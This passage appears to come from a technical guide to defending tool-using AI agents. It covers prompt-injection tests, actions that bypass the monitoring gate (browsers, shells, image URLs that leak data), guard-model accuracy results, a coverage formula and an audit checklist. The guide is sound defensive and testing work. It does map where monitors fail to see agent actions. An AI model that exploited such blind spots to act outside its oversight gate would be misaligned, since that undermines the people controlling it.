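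Tests that give the agent false information should therefore include cases where the agent should act but a false claim could lead it to do nothing. The tester can run each task with a true statement and then with a false one, keeping everything else the same. A changed decision is a fault if the agent had a trusted source, such as `payment_status`, and didn't consult it, but not if the agent had no way to verify the statement. A developer can require that lookup before the agent either pays or skips a bill, which adds one call per bill.

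Checks on the agent's actions also struggle to stop misleading answers, because an answer can mislead the user without a tool call. Most of the attacks that MELON missed, for instance, needed none. Code can write the factual part of the final report directly from the receipts, for example "Paid €84.20 to account 2210", and list planned actions that didn't happen. This makes the report less flexible, and it doesn't work for advice. If a hostile review persuades the agent to recommend an overpriced product, the user makes the purchase, so no check on the agent's actions can prevent it. Showing the source of each recommendation gives the user a chance to notice the manipulation.

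### Actions outside the gate

Benchmark tests tend to miss this gap. AgentDojo's software runs every tool call and fetch itself, so a defence tested there can inspect all of them. Dongol points out that a defence can't inspect everything if the agent runs a browser whose traffic doesn't pass through the monitor. A similar problem arises with a shell if the gate approves the command but doesn't control what the resulting program does.

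Even displaying an answer can leak private data. If the answer contains an image from the stranger's server, the user's device requests it, and the web address in that request can contain the data. The agent has made no tool call, so the request does not appear in the gate's log. The developer can block outside images and automatic link previews, though this makes the display plainer.

The best test uses a record that the agent's software doesn't produce. In a sandbox, the tester can place a made-up password in the mailbox and search all outgoing traffic for it. For payments, the tester can compare the gate's log with the test bank's statement. Any payment on the statement without a matching approval in the log bypassed the gate.

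### Work that no plan covers

Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because without a plan there is no standard to measure them against. A low attack success rate on the kind of work these agents do also means little if the tested agent completes none of it, as happened with CaMeL on AgentDyn.

A more useful measure is the share of side effects that the plan covered before the agent read any untrusted text. Suppose an agent makes ten changes while it investigates failed payments, and the original plan covered four. The other six depended on a later check, so the tester should report the miss rate for those six kinds of change separately. An average over all ten would make the later check look better than it is. The developer can reduce the uncovered share by having the agent investigate with read-only tools and then ask the user to approve a new plan for any changes. This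 interrupts the user at least once per task.

### How well guard models judge a trace

Many systems use a model to make decisions that fixed rules can't. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general models and seven specialised guard models in this role. The researchers took successful traces from a benchmark of tool use and edited each one to introduce one of 12 kinds of problem, such as a hostile instruction, a leaked password or an invented argument. They cut each trace at the edited step, so the guard had to judge that step without seeing what came next. The final set has about 90 traces for each kind of problem.

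The table shows some of their results. In the first four rows, the models received a list of risks and answered only "safe" or "unsafe". In the last row, the model chose between "benign" and four broad categories of risk. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two preceding columns, so a guard that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Guard model | Unsafe traces identified | Harmless traces passed | Balanced accuracy |
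| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.9% | 56.7% | 62.8% |
| Llama3-8B-Guard | 23.2% | 96.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.0% | 50.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.9% | 9.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, with categories | 83.2% | 84.0% | 83.6% |

The best model with a simple safe-or-unsafe question reached only 62.8%. General models tended to flag too much, and specialised guards too little. (The paper's averages for unsafe traces appear to include the harmless ones by mistake. Correcting this would raise the best score to about 63.3% and lower the detection rate of Llama3-8B-Guard to about 18%.)

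Chen and colleagues conclude that asking guards for categories makes them more accurate, but their evidence comes mostly from the Qwen3 family. When asked for categories, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell to 47.1%, and it passed only 41.1% of the harmless traces. A developer should therefore test the chosen model both with and without categories.

The type of problem matters even more. With the simple question, gpt-oss-120b identified every trace with a leaked access key but only 17.8% of those with an invented argument value. Chen and colleagues produced the invented values by removing a required value from the user's request, so the agent had to make one up. The electricity errand is similar because the account number is missing, although the stranger's email supplies a number for the agent to copy.

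Guards that were good at reading structured data did better on this benchmark (a correlation of about 0.8). Resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety training, had almost no correlation with performance (0.05). A good score on a jailbreak test is therefore a poor reason to choose a model as a guard for tool calls. Accuracy was higher on traces of 15 or more steps than on those with five.

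The same model can score very differently on different benchmarks. In *StepGuard*'s tests, GPT-5.4's accuracy ranged from 65.9% on ATBench to 93.9% on TS-Bench-Dojo. *ATBench* (2026) gives each completed trace a single label and doesn't mark the step where it became unsafe, so even a high score there wouldn't show that a guard can flag an unsafe action, such as a payment, before it happens.

### Calculating coverage

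A developer can combine three shares into a rough estimate of how many bad actions the checks stop. Let i be the share of side effects that pass through the gate, j the share of those that the check has enough information to judge, and d the share of bad actions that it catches among the ones it can judge. Then

share stopped = i × j × d.

If the gate intercepts 90% of side effects, the check can judge 80% of those, and it catches 95% of the bad ones, it stops 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 68.4% of bad actions. Out of 1,000 bad actions:

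| What happens | Number |
| --- | --- |
| They bypass the gate | 100 |
| They reach the gate, but the check can't judge them | 180 |
| The check judges them and wrongly allows them | 36 |
| The check stops them | 684 |

A published detection rate of 95% covers only the last two rows. Raising that rate to 100% would increase the total to only 72%, while finding trusted values for half of the actions that the check can't judge would increase it to about 77%. If the check missed 38.7% of violations, as the simulated robot watcher did, the total would be about 44%.

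The developer could also have the gate refuse everything it can't judge. It would then stop 86.4% of bad actions but also refuse 18% of harmless side effects.

The calculation assumes that bad actions are no more likely than other actions to fall into a gap. This may be roughly true of honest mistakes, but attackers will look for the gaps. If 60% of the bad actions that reach the gate are of a kind the check can't judge, the share stopped falls to about 34%. The formula also leaves out misleading answers and actions that the agent wrongly failed to take. It gives a €2,000 payment the same weight as a misfiled email, so a developer should calculate coverage separately for the actions that could do the most harm.

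### An audit list

An outside reviewer should have access to a test copy of the system, the gate's logs and the accounts the agent can change. Several of these checks come from Dongol's conditions for a secure deployment.

1. List every route by which the agent can change or send something, including shells, browsers, tools on the provider's servers and images in answers. Compare the gate's log with independent records.
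2. For each consequential action, list the arguments and the trusted source for each one. Mark an argument as unchecked if it has no such source.
3. Find out who can write to each trusted source, including the agent itself.
4. Check that the developer has reviewed and frozen the tool descriptions, since hostile ones can contaminate the plan before any check runs.
5. Turn off the verifier and propose a payment. The gate should refuse it.
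6. Send two payments at the same moment, each within the budget but together above it. The gate should decide on them one after the other and refuse the second.
7. Change the account number after the user has approved a payment. The executor should reject the altered call.
8. Start a new session and look for anything that remains from untrusted text in the old one, including stored memories and summaries.
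9. Find out who can see the gate's refusals. An error message that reaches an outsider may reveal private data or help an attacker find a way past the check.
10. Run a test for each of the six gaps, with a harmless counterpart for every harmful case. Report missed attacks, false alarms and unfinished tasks separately.
11. If the system uses a second model, give both models the same attacks and count how often both fail, because their errors may be correlated.
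12. Add cases that existing benchmarks don't cover. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes SafeAudit, which generates 500 cases in 25 subcategories to look for unsafe behaviour that rules based on existing benchmarks would allow.
13. Ask whether the people who tested the defence knew how it works and could adapt to it.
14. Recalculate coverage for payments, deletions and outgoing messages, using the results of these tests in place of the developer's estimates.
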